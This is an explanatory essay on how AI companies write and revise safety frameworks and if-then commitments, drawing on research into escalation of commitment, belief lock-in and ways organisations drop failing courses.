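# How AI companies can make credible safety commitments and still change their minds

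## What do AI companies promise, and what can go wrong with a promise?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which abilities would make its models dangerous, how it will test for them, and what precautions it will take once a model has them. The frameworks address large-scale dangers, and most cover help with making biological weapons, automated cyberattacks, and AI that takes over AI research. Companies began writing these documents voluntarily in 2023, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require them.

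AI companies usually build their safety promises from if-then commitments. The company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y must be in place, and that it will delay the model if the safeguard is not ready. A safeguard might be a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, or protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who gets hold of the weights can run the model and remove its restrictions.

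### Where the frameworks came from

METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (September 2023) was the first full statement of the idea. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It wanted each developer to name the capabilities it could not yet handle safely, the protections it relied on, and the tests that would give early warning. The developer would also say whether it was prepared to pause, and how outsiders could check all this and learn of policy changes in advance. The proposal was attractive partly because people who disagreed about the danger could agree on the promise. Someone who expected dangerous models soon would expect the safeguards soon, while a sceptic would expect the company to pay for some tests and little else. METR did not think voluntary promises would be enough and did not offer them as a substitute for regulation.

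Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first such policy the same month and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for dangerous biological materials. The models of the day were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic promised to define level 4 before its models reached level 3. The system implied a temporary pause in training if the company's models advanced faster than its safety work. Only the board could approve changes, after consulting an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Yet in the same announcement Anthropic described the commitments as its "current best guess" and said that course corrections would almost certainly be necessary. By July 2026 it had revised the policy eight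 times.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with frameworks of their own. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). The signatories included Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. They also agreed that, in the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set in advance. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lets these approaches "evolve", provided the companies tell the public and give reasons.

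The number of frameworks grew quickly after that. The August 2024 edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* covered three detailed policies. The December 2025 edition covered twelve, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Ten of these companies were among the sixteen at Seoul. METR noted in March 2025 that IBM and Samsung had published similar documents, which it did not include.

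| Element | Policies that contain it, of 12 (METR, December 2025) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Provision for updating the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

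METR found that all twelve companies had policies that allowed for later changes, and that eight named conditions under which they would stop developing a model. That count predates February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause. The policies cover the same topics, but often vaguely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on how well it defined the amount of risk it would tolerate, often because the thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

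### One commitment, taken apart

The parts of a promise are easiest to see in the biological weapons case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before a complete rewrite, contains all of them.

The trigger is the stated condition that brings the duty into force. Here it was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic measured the help against what such people could do with the online resources available in 2023, given funding and up to a year. OpenAI has a similar trigger, but its baseline is the tools available in 2021. Neither company put a number on how much help is too much. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer by Holden Karnofsky,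 who helped to develop the idea, sketches a more precise trigger. It would be met if the model's advice gave a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, a better than one-in-ten chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

A conclusive test would mean asking novices to build and release a weapon, so researchers have to use substitutes. They can give volunteers laboratory tasks with a harmless stand-in for the pathogen, which is slow and expensive, or ask the model biology questions, which is quick. The quick tests are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that fails them would probably give poor advice on weapons, but passing them doesn't show much either way. Anthropic required its staff to test a version of the model without safety training and make the case that it was unlikely to reach the threshold. If they could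 not, the company would act as though the model had crossed it.

A model that crossed the threshold needed safeguards that Anthropic called the ASL-3 standard. Specialists hired to attack the system had to show that a realistic attacker was highly unlikely to consistently get dangerous help from it. Anthropic also had to protect the model's weights well against criminals, terrorists and corporate spies, though not against a state programme targeting the company specifically.

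If the safeguards were late, Anthropic could first use quicker interim measures that gave the same assurance. If that was not possible, it would replace the model with a weaker one, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place. The company said the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

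The escape clause, a term that permits departure from the commitment in named circumstances, was in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed the threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total danger. Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. METR's original proposal had a similar exception with a harsher condition, that a company using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

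This kind of exception blurs the distinction between unilateral and competitor-contingent commitments, which is very important for credibility. A unilateral commitment holds whatever competitors do, while a competitor-contingent one holds only if other developers act similarly or are well behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes an openly contingent promise to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model.

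The last part is the revision procedure, the rules on who may change the commitment and how. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them in consultation with the Trust. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and record the differences in a change log.

### Promises, procedures, forecasts and beliefs

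A framework contains different kinds of statements, which fail in different ways. "We will pause training until the security standard is met" is in effect a promise to act, and the company breaks it if training continues. Anthropic also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". That is a promise to follow a procedure, which a company can keep while releasing a dangerous model. When Anthropic wrote that its security standard would take roughly 5–10% of its employees, it was making a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone breaking a promise.

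Companies also make public statements of belief, such as Anthropic's 2023 statement that more capable models would present increasingly severe risks. A company should revise such a statement when the evidence changes, rather than keep it for the sake of consistency. AI Lab Watch, which tracks AI companies' promises, advises them to distinguish their plans for various situations from binding commitments. Anthropic now does this for one set of safety goals, which it publishes as its Frontier Safety Roadmap. It says the goals are "not hard commitments" and publicly grades itself on them.

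### The forecasts inside an if-then commitment

An if-then commitment reads as a promise to act, but it is only a sensible promise if several unstated forecasts come true.

A promise tied to a trigger assumes that the company will be able to tell when a model has reached it. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that it would probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous capability completely. By February 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It had supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out before they finish. The company called its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Anthropic (2026) also admitted that ruling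 out that a model had reached its trigger for automated AI research took judgements "more subjective than we would like".

This kind of doubt doesn't have to stop a company from keeping its promise. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* explains that in May 2025 the company switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, before it had determined whether the model needed them. But the safeguards were ready by then, and the company later judged their cost reasonable. If the only cautious response had been to withdraw the model, erring on the side of caution under the same uncertainty would have been much more expensive.

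The promise also assumes that somebody can build the safeguard in time. In version 2.2, Anthropic said it believed the required safeguards were "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning". This proved true for ASL-3. For higher levels, the company now thinks the protections might be impossible without collective action, and it cites a report in which the research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". METR had already written in 2023 that some capabilities would require protections far beyond anything available, and that a policy might then commit the developer to an indefinite pause.

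Finally, the promise depends on the assumption that stopping will help. From the start, METR worried that cautious developers might slow down while incautious ones did not. Anthropic now argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the institute GovAI, accept in their commentary *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this collective problem is real, but they think an actual pause would have been a credible signal of danger and could have stirred others to act. Tests of Anthropic's own model cannot settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on what competitors and governments would do.

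### Two ways to fail

When one of these forecasts is wrong, or keeping the promise turns out to be expensive, the company can fail either by dropping the promise or by keeping it.

Suppose an AI company promises not to release any model that could coach a novice through making a pathogen until the model's filters have withstood 1,000 hours of expert attack. Two years later, it builds a model with that ability. The experts get through the filters after 200 hours, and a rival launches a comparable product the same week. The board amends the promise so that the filters need only "substantially reduce" misuse, and the company releases the model. Nobody at the company has learned anything new about the danger. The company dropped its original promise because keeping it would have meant holding the model back while a rival sold a comparable one, which is the kind of pressure the promise was meant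 to withstand.

Suppose a second company fully means to keep its word. It has promised to stop training if its model gives novices real help with a pathogen, and its chief executive has said in public that the model is far from that point. In a laboratory trial, novices with the model then complete twice as many steps as novices without it. The reviewers notice that the sample is small and that several volunteers had worked in a laboratory before. Both objections are fair, but last year's trial had the same weaknesses and nobody raised them, because its result was reassuring. The company reports that the model is below the threshold and continues training. This is belief lock-in, where a past commitment has made it hard for people to change their minds, or to say that they have.

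A company can also keep doing what it promised after the reasons for it no longer hold. Suppose a company has pledged to block every question about some family of viruses. It later learns that the answers don't help attackers and that the filter mostly blocks vaccine researchers. It keeps the filter anyway, because removing it would look like a retreat.

The incentive behind the misread trial is real. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic justified rewriting its policy partly by arguing that if crossing a threshold triggers a pause or very costly measures, the company has a reason not to declare that a model has crossed it. This does not show that anyone at Anthropic acted on that incentive.

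*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that when companies don't publish changes to their commitments and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from a weakened commitment. Anthropic did publish a change in October 2024, when it stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own as an automatic trigger for stronger safeguards and made it a prompt for further testing. It said it no longer believed such abilities, at the levels it had first considered, required ASL-3 safeguards. This may have been the kind of correction a good policy should allow, and readers can at least argue with it because Anthropic published its reason.

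Making promises harder to amend would not solve this on its own. It would have helped with the company that rewrote its filter rule in the week of a rival's launch, but it would have made it harder for the company with the awkward laboratory trial to admit what the trial had found.

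## Does committing in public make people cling to a course or a belief?

In the invented case of the awkward laboratory trial, the chief executive had already said publicly that the model was far from dangerous. Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied whether a statement like that makes people hold on to a plan or a belief. The answer is less settled than the fame of the early experiments suggests. Being responsible for a decision sometimes leads people to put more into it when it fails, an effect called escalation of commitment. But attempts to replicate the founding experiment have not gone well. There is better evidence that onlookers trust a leader who sticks to a failing plan more than one who drops it.

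### Staw's investment experiment

The founding experiment is Barry Staw's "Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy" (1976), cited more than 3,000 times. Staw asked 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois to play the finance officer of an imaginary company with falling profits. The company had $10 million to invest in either its consumer products division or its industrial products division. Some participants chose the division themselves and wrote a brief justification. Others learned that a different finance officer had already chosen.

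Everyone then saw five years of results, which Staw had fixed in advance. For some participants, the chosen division recovered while the other kept declining, and for the rest the reverse happened. Finally, each participant divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Staw measured commitment by how much of this went to the division that received the first investment.

Participants gave more to the earlier choice if they had made it themselves, and more if it had turned out badly. Those who had picked the failing division themselves gave it the most. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025) estimated the size of these effects in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*. Leaving aside variation due to the other factors, responsibility accounted for about 6% of the differences between participants, the outcome for about 7%, and the combination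 of the two for about 2%. Staw's explanation depends on this last, small effect. He thought people invested more in a failing choice of their own so that they could go on believing it had been sound.

Dhanda and colleagues ran the experiment again with 400 American adults, whom they recruited online in 2018, and published their plan of analysis beforehand. These are the average sums that participants gave to the division chosen earlier, out of $20 million:

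| Result of the first investment | Participant had chosen it | Someone else had chosen it |
|---|---|---|
| Division did well | $11.49 million | $9.02 million |
| Division did badly | $8.41 million | $6.99 million |

People again favoured a division they had chosen themselves. But they gave less to a division that had done badly, the reverse of what Staw found. Those who had made the choice gave $3.1 million less after a bad result than after a good one, and the others gave $2.0 million less. The difference between those figures could easily be chance, but it is no evidence that responsible people ignored bad news.

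Dhanda and colleagues still count the result as support for self-justification. That support seems weak, because people should feel the most need to justify a choice that has failed, and here they favoured their own choice no more after failure than after success. A simpler explanation is that someone who picked the consumer division thought it was the better business and did not entirely change their mind after seeing a few years of figures.

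In *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection*, Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021) tried to replicate Staw's result in Poland with 365 people, using his materials in translation, and found no effect of responsibility. Participants put more money into whichever division was doing better. However, the researchers left out the step in which participants wrote down a reason for their first choice, because they thought it would also affect memory. This omission matters for AI companies because a company that publishes a safety framework has put its reasons in writing.

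Earlier results were also mixed. *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm* (Singer and Singer, 1986) tested only the condition in which people should escalate most, where they were responsible and the news was bad, and found no escalation. *Psychological Antecedents of Escalation Behavior* (1996), a study of 257 undergraduates, found that responsibility and bad results both contributed to escalation, but that escalation could happen without them. Białek and colleagues list a successful replication with simulated management decisions, a failed one in marketing, and a study in which German but not Chinese participants escalated. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a public database of replications, lists one mixed and one failed attempt and does not yet include the 2025 study.

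The most cited summary of the wider field is a 2012 meta-analysis by Sleesman and colleagues, which pooled more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more when they have already spent more money or time. That deserves more weight than any single failed replication. But a meta-analysis shares the weaknesses of the studies it pools, including journals' tendency to publish positive results, and Staw's finding held up poorly when researchers repeated his experiment with larger samples. Escalation seems to happen, but not reliably every time the person responsible for a decision gets bad news.

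### Why people might escalate

Self-justification is one of several explanations, and the others predict different behaviour.

Sunk costs are money or effort that people have already spent and cannot get back. If sunk costs drive escalation, people should persist because the money has gone, no matter who spent it. In a common test, a company has completed 90% of a product when a competitor launches a better one, and participants decide whether to pay for the rest. More of them agree to pay than when the company has spent nothing. In one version where it had spent nothing, over 85% refused. People also honour other people's sunk costs. Białek and colleagues describe work by Christopher Olivola in which people were more willing to keep eating a bland cake because somebody else had put time and money into it. Self-justification can't explain that, because the person eating had made no decision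 to defend.

In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2021) used a real task instead of imaginary companies. Participants worked to earn a lottery and could then exchange it for a plainly better one, but 23% kept the worse lottery. The researchers attributed about a third of the effect to the endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue things one already owns. Past effort therefore appears to influence some people's choices, although most participants made the exchange.

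Some sunk-cost experiments change both how much has been spent and how close the project is to completion, so nobody can tell which one the participants responded to. The two usually rise together in any large project a company takes on, and being close to finishing is a good reason to continue.

Loss framing is the idea that people take bigger risks when they see themselves as losing. If so, putting more money into a failing project is a gamble to recover the loss, and it should tempt anyone who inherits the loss as well as the person who caused it. The 2025 replication offers little support for this, because both groups gave less to the failing division. But it is an imperfect test, because participants had to invest the money in one division or the other, and either could look like the gamble.

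A related idea is that people persist because they expect to regret quitting. Dhanda and colleagues tested this with 568 people and an imaginary $10 bet on whether a bus would arrive soon. They varied whether the participant had made the original bet, and whether someone who backed out would learn if the bus had come. Neither detectably affected people's willingness to continue, contrary to the earlier study that Dhanda and colleagues were repeating.

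The remaining explanation, saving face, matters most for public promises because it predicts that people will escalate more when others are watching.

### What an audience changes

Dorison, Umphres and Lerner tested that prediction in *Staying the Course* (2021). Participants read about the nearly finished product and the better competitor, then decided whether to continue. Some knew that their decision would stay private, while others knew that another player would see it and then choose how much money to entrust to them. Among the 1,589 participants left after exclusions, being watched made no detectable difference. The best estimate was a 5% increase in the odds of continuing, with a plausible range from a 16% decrease to a 32% increase.

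The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed how others would judge them, so they act in private as if watched. That is possible, but the experiment can't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that people weren't trying to save face. It also involved strangers making a single choice for small stakes, none of whom had spent two years living with a promise they had made to the public.

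The same researchers tested how observers judge people who escalate. In their first experiment, 429 people judged a chief executive who had either finished the inferior product or cut the company's losses. They rated the one who carried on as having more integrity and goodwill. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and may have been chance. They also rated the persistent executive as slightly funnier, so some of these differences may reflect a general liking for that executive. In the second experiment, 602 people received a small sum and could pass any part of it, which the experimenters would triple, to a person who had made one of the two decisions. On average, they passed on 60% of their money to someone who had escalated and 47% to someone who had not.

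This trust was partly deserved. When it was the decision makers' turn to share money, those who had escalated returned 35% on average and the others 31%, so persistence was a real but weak sign of reliability.

If the public trusts people who stick to what they started, then an AI company that breaks a safety promise should lose some trust, and that risk helps make the promise believable. But an executive who drops a plan for good reasons may lose trust too. Georgetown University reports that experienced executives repeatedly told the researchers about the political damage of abandoning commitments. It also describes later work in which leaders reduced the problem by pledging in advance to change course under stated conditions.

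### Holding on to a belief

Older experiments on opinion come closer to testing whether people cling to a belief than studies of whether they keep funding a project. In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard asked people which of several lines matched another in length, after they had heard others confidently give wrong answers. Before hearing those answers, some participants wrote their own judgement on an erasable pad and wiped it clean. Others wrote it on paper that nobody would collect, or on a sheet that they signed and expected to hand in. Writing an answer down made people less likely to repeat the group's mistake. The erasable pad had the weakest effect, and private paper worked about as well as the signed sheet.

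Here, too, most of the effect came from making a definite commitment, and making it public added little. Commitment helped people to be right in this case, because they had seen the lines correctly and the group was wrong, so being stubborn protected their judgement from social pressure. A safety team might benefit in the same way if it records its judgement of a model before hearing what the sales department thinks. But being stubborn becomes a problem when the new information is better than the old judgement.

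Charles Kiesler, who studied the psychology of commitment in the 1960s and 1970s, argued that committing to a view mostly makes it harder to attack rather than changing it. In one of his field studies, women signed a petition, and some of them later received a leaflet opposing its cause. The leaflet made signers more willing to work for the cause, while women who had not signed became less willing. If executives react the same way, outside criticism of a position they have signed could strengthen their support for it. However, signing a petition is a small, easy act, and the study doesn't show how people whose job is to review evidence would react.

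Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger showed in 1989 that expecting to justify a view affects people's thinking differently depending on whether they have already stated it. They asked participants to write down their thoughts on controversial political questions and to state their positions. Some expected to explain their views to another person. If they wrote their thoughts before taking a position, and did not know what the other person believed, they tended to consider several sides and anticipate objections. If they had already taken a position, they tended to defend it without weighing the evidence again, which is called bolstering.

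Bolstering would explain why the reviewers of the laboratory trial raised their fair objections only when the result was unwelcome. Someone who is bolstering can be honest about each point and still reach the wrong conclusion, because they only look for points on one side. So asking a company to explain itself may make it more careful if the request comes before the company has announced its view of a model, but may work badly afterwards.

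In the 1989 experiment, participants wrote down their political attitudes within one session. Evidence from safety tests usually limits what people can plausibly argue more than political questions do. But where that evidence is ambiguous, as Anthropic has said of its biology tests, a company has plenty of room to justify the position it has already taken.

### When persistence makes sense

Much of this research treats persistence as a mistake, and critics have objected to that for decades. Staw's participants did not have enough information to know which division deserved the money. They could have defended either choice, since a struggling division might have needed investment most. *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon* (Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues, 1988) models how organisations recommit resources to a project, and its model produced the pattern that others call escalation without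 anybody in it making an error. A project can run past the point where it pays because its managers made reasonable decisions with the information they had.

*Exploring the Determinants of Reinvestment Decisions* points out that people can persist too long with something futile or abandon something successful too early. The second mistake gets less attention, but Chip Heath found it in experiments published in 1995. People set a budget for a project and refused to exceed it even when the remaining work would have paid for itself. Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2020), as summarised by Białek and colleagues, found the usual sunk-cost effect when they gave people hypothetical scenarios, but the reverse effect when the same people made actual choices in an experimental task.

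That last result seriously weakens any prediction of what executives will do that is based on what students say they would do. It also suggests that companies may abandon safety promises too early, for example by dropping a filter standard in the week of a competitor's launch. Some stubbornness would be useful with precautions, which are particularly vulnerable to being dropped early because they cost money every month and their benefit, if they work, is that a disaster doesn't happen.

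A company's keeping a promise or a research plan under criticism is not evidence of bias. One would have to know whether it would make the same decision today if it had no past decision to defend. It probably would not choose a filter that mostly blocks vaccine researchers, but it may well choose an expensive one that still stops novices from getting help with a pathogen.

### From one person to a company

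In most escalation experiments, one person makes one decision about an imaginary firm. *Exploring the Determinants of Reinvestment Decisions* notes that almost none of the experiments on responsibility have real consequences for the participants. There is some evidence of sunk-cost behaviour outside the laboratory. For instance, doctors continued an unsuccessful treatment that they would not have started for another patient with the same symptoms. But an AI company makes a series of decisions over years, and it has a board, staff with different interests, and critics who read its documents.

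Dunegan tested, in a working organisation, advice that Staw and his colleague Jerry Ross had drawn mainly from experiments on students. The results gave conditional support to the advice that a different person should make the later decisions, but did not support the claim that lowering the risk attached to failure would reduce escalation.

The best-known organisational case is the Shoreham nuclear power station in New York State. *Vicarious Entrapment* recounts that the Long Island Lighting Company set out in 1965 to build it for about $70 million and have it running by 1973. The company continued despite cost overruns, trouble with regulators and growing evidence that the plant made no economic sense. It spent over $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially, and finally agreed to abandon it in 1989.

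Ross and Staw (1993) argued that different forces kept the Shoreham plant going at different times. At first the plant looked like good business. Later, managers had their own judgement and reputation to defend, and eventually the company had so much money in the plant that its survival was at stake. A deal with the state then made it possible to stop by letting the company recover much of the cost from its customers. Bias explains rather little about why the company continued once its survival was at stake. A utility that would go bankrupt by quitting has a reason to continue, even if society would be better off without the plant.

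The Shoreham nuclear plant had regulators, shareholders and angry neighbours, and none of them stopped it quickly. This counts against the idea that a company with enough critics will correct itself. But it is only one case, and researchers picked it because it went so badly wrong, while utilities that cancelled a reactor after a year drew little attention.

A board might be less attached to a decision than the executives who made it. In the 2025 replication, people gave about $1.4 million less to a failing division if somebody else had chosen it. But a board only has that advantage if its members took no part in the original decision. Anthropic's board had to approve changes to its safety policy, so its directors share responsibility for the policy they are supposed to judge. Staff could be biased in either direction, because engineers who have spent a year on a model have a stake in its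 release, and people who have spent a year on a safeguard have a stake in the claim that it is necessary.

Dorison and colleagues asked ordinary people about a stranger, but a company's leaders answer to several audiences. Investors might punish a chief executive for keeping an expensive promise, while regulators or employees might punish the same person for dropping it. How strongly leaders feel bound by what they have said, including about AI risk, probably depends on whose good opinion they need most at the time.

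These findings make belief lock-in at AI companies plausible, especially where test results are ambiguous and the people interpreting them have already taken a public position. But they aren't direct evidence about AI companies, and they give no basis for estimating how often lock-in happens. Staw's experiment is also not enough to explain any particular decision.

### The promise and the race

People at an AI company might cling to at least two commitments: its promise to take precautions and its effort to build the most capable models it can. Escalation could mean keeping safeguards or a pause after the reasons for them have gone, or continuing to train and release models after the evidence has turned against doing so. Critics of rigid promises usually have outdated precautions in mind, but Shoreham looks much more like continuing to build despite the evidence.

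Sunk costs mostly push AI companies to keep racing. Anthropic once expected its ASL-3 security standard to occupy only a small share of its employees, which suggests that most of its investment was elsewhere. People can also create sunk costs on purpose. An executive in the American nuclear industry once explained that no government would abandon a $200 billion national investment, so the trick was to get more plants under construction before the opposition noticed. An AI developer with half-built data centres could use the same argument against a pause, even without any sunk-cost bias of its own.

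Public statements can also make people more likely to change course. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* lists publicly stated limits and stopping points among the pressures that push people to abandon a failing project. An if-then commitment is a public stopping point. If a chief executive has said "we will stop if the model can do this" and the model can now do it, the executive has to explain why the company is still going, whereas without that statement the person who wants to stop would have to explain why.

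That pressure works only if the company admits that it has reached the stopping point. When a test result is ambiguous, the company can read it as just below the threshold, formally keep its promise, and release the model on schedule. People who want the company to keep its word and people who want it to make progress can then agree on the same mistaken reading.

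## What helps people and organisations let go of a failing course?

Researchers have tried to help people drop failing projects by setting limits in advance, changing how managers are judged, and handing the decision to someone new. Some of these remedies seem to work. But a remedy may never take effect if the company can interpret an ambiguous result as just below the threshold. The most useful study for AI companies is therefore about a bank where lenders graded their own borrowers and could use those grades to avoid extra oversight.

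### Limits set in advance

The simplest remedy is to decide beforehand when to stop. In 1979, Joel Brockner, Myril Shaw and Jeffrey Rubin let people spend money in the hope of winning a jackpot, and those who had announced a limit beforehand tended to spend less. Participants also spent more when the game continued by default than when they had to choose to continue. The business school ESCP advises managers to publicly state the largest loss they will accept, because someone who stops at a stated limit is harder to accuse of inconsistency.

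In *Deescalation Strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) compared several remedies. One of the three that worked best was to set minimum targets and change policy if the project missed them.

It seems to matter who sets the limit. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, presented senior executives with a failing new product and tested five aids to help them drop it. Better information did not help much, and neither did having the executives commit at launch to their own decision rules. The aids that worked best were a predetermined stopping rule and a new person to make the decision. A likely reason is that someone who has just decided to launch a product expects it to do well, and so writes a rule that only a disaster would trigger. AI companies write their own safety frameworks, often while planning the models those frameworks will cover.

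Limits can also make people stop too early, as in Heath's budget experiments. His participants compared what they had spent so far with the budget, when they should have compared the cost of the next step with its benefit. They overspent mainly when they had set no budget or could not easily track their costs. A budget therefore gets people to stop without improving their judgement about whether they should.

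Stopping was the right answer in every earlier test of remedies for sticking with a failing course, according to *A critical evaluation of different interventions against escalation of commitment*, the outline of a project that began in 2012 with money from the DFG, Germany's main research funder. Such tests can't show whether a remedy improves people's judgement or just makes them quit more readily. If an AI company capped its spending on any one safeguard, for example, it would get rid of some useless filters but also lose good ones that took longer than expected to build.

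### Judging people on how they decided

Simonson and Staw also found that people let go of a failing course more readily when they were judged on how they made a decision instead of how it turned out. A manager who expects blame for a loss has a reason to keep gambling on a recovery. If the manager is judged on how they made the decision, they can cut the loss and still get a good review.

The finding has not replicated. Another team that wanted to build on it first followed the original materials and procedure as closely as they could, and found no effect. They then ran a second experiment with more participants and a stronger version of the treatment, and accountability again made no difference. *Process Accountability, Information Search, Time* offers a possible defence of the finding, which is that this kind of accountability makes people search for information more fairly and needs time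 to work. But the first replication copied the original procedure closely, so timing is unlikely to explain the different results.

The benefit may also depend on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people made judgements from several clues. Those who had to account for their method did better when each clue counted separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on the others. Assessing a dangerous capability looks more like the second, harder kind of task. For instance, a model's high score on a biology quiz means more if novices also do better in the laboratory with its help.

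Anthropic's promised outside review of "procedural compliance" was a form of process accountability. Such a review can catch a skipped test or a missing signature, but there is little evidence that it would make executives less attached to a conclusion they had already announced.

Simonson and Staw's other successful remedy was to make failure less threatening, though the workplace test by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon (1989) did not support a similar idea. The effect may depend on exactly what the organisation rewards. In a recent experiment, an award for failed projects reduced escalation if it was given for stopping early, but not if it was given for taking risks. A former chief executive of Eastman Kodak seems to have thought the same way. He told a class of executives that he counted a team as a success when it rightly gave up on a product, and he called one such project "the world's fastest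 failure".

### Giving the decision to someone else

A new decision maker has no earlier choice to defend, so may find it easier to abandon a failing course. *Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) tested this using nine years of records from 132 California banks. Turnover among senior executives predicted both write-offs of bad loans and provisions for losses, the money a bank sets aside for loans it may not recover.

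This is better evidence than a classroom exercise, but it has more than one explanation. New executives can blame old loans on their predecessors, and clearing those loans out early makes later years look better. They may be more honest about bad loans, or just biased for a different reason. Banks also don't replace executives at random, and some executives may have left because they saw the losses coming.

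An experiment described by UNC Kenan-Flagler, a business school, avoids that last problem. Student teams advised a simulated company with falling revenues. After two of the three sessions, half the teams got a new leader from another team. The teams with new leaders were less likely to put more into failing tactics and more likely to replace them.

However, a fresh decision maker may bring the same beliefs. Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006), in *Stuck in the Past*, varied how far managers took part in a product launch, how optimistic they were at the start, and how badly the product then did. They modelled a manager's revised estimate of something specific, such as market share, roughly like this:

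*revised estimate = a × new figures + b × earlier estimate + c × earlier opinion of the whole product*

A sensible manager uses the new figures and gives some weight to the earlier estimate, which may still contain information. General enthusiasm for the product should add nothing, so *c* should be zero. If *c* is positive, the manager is reading the market share figures too favourably because they like the product.

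Biyalogorsky and colleagues concluded that escalation came mainly from this misuse of early optimism, and that it could happen even when managers had taken no part in the original decision. In *Preference-based escalation*, Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey make a similar argument about the experiments on responsibility. People who choose an option usually prefer it, while those who inherit one include both supporters and sceptics. A newcomer who would have made the same choice may be no readier to abandon it than the person who made it.

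Personal ties can also make it harder to let go. Kellogg School of Management's *Don't stand by me* (2009) reports research by Adam Galinsky and colleagues suggesting that a failing project should go to an outsider with no connection to the old boss. A lender's closeness to the borrower may have a similar effect. *Relationship banking and escalating commitments to bad loans* found that between 1994 and 2002, small Texas banks in less populous counties stuck with bad loans more than those in more populous counties.

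Support for replacing the decision maker is therefore broad but uneven. FORRT lists a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt as mixed, because the first of their two experiments gave no evidence that the effect was stable over time. Replacement can also change how people behave before it happens. In an experiment on project budgets, new superiors were more sceptical when costs overran, but the overruns got bigger. Subordinates expected a tougher second review, so they concentrated on winning the first round of funding by understating their costs.

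### Intervention avoidance

In *Banking on commitment*, McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002) studied a bank that used such remedies on its commercial loans. If a borrower's risk grade became bad enough, the bank monitored the loan officer more closely or put someone else in charge of the loan. Both measures reduced escalation, but some loan officers resisted moving borrowers into the grades that would trigger them. This is intervention avoidance, which means classifying a case to keep it just short of the category that would bring scrutiny or other burdens.

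Even a conscientious person might do this. Suppose a bank grades its borrowers from 1 to 5, and a grade of 4 brings in a second lender to examine the file. A furniture maker on grade 3 has had two bad quarters. Its lender thinks 4 is slightly more accurate, but the firm is waiting to hear about a large order, so a 3 is defensible. The firm's condition has changed only a little, but if the lender moved it to 4, a colleague would read the old memos and the lender might lose the account. The lender keeps the grade at 3 and waits for news of the order.

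The next decision is now harder, even though nobody has lied. If the order is delayed and next quarter's figures are about the same, the lender would have to explain rating the firm a 4 after rating it a 3, so the easiest course is to find another reason to wait.

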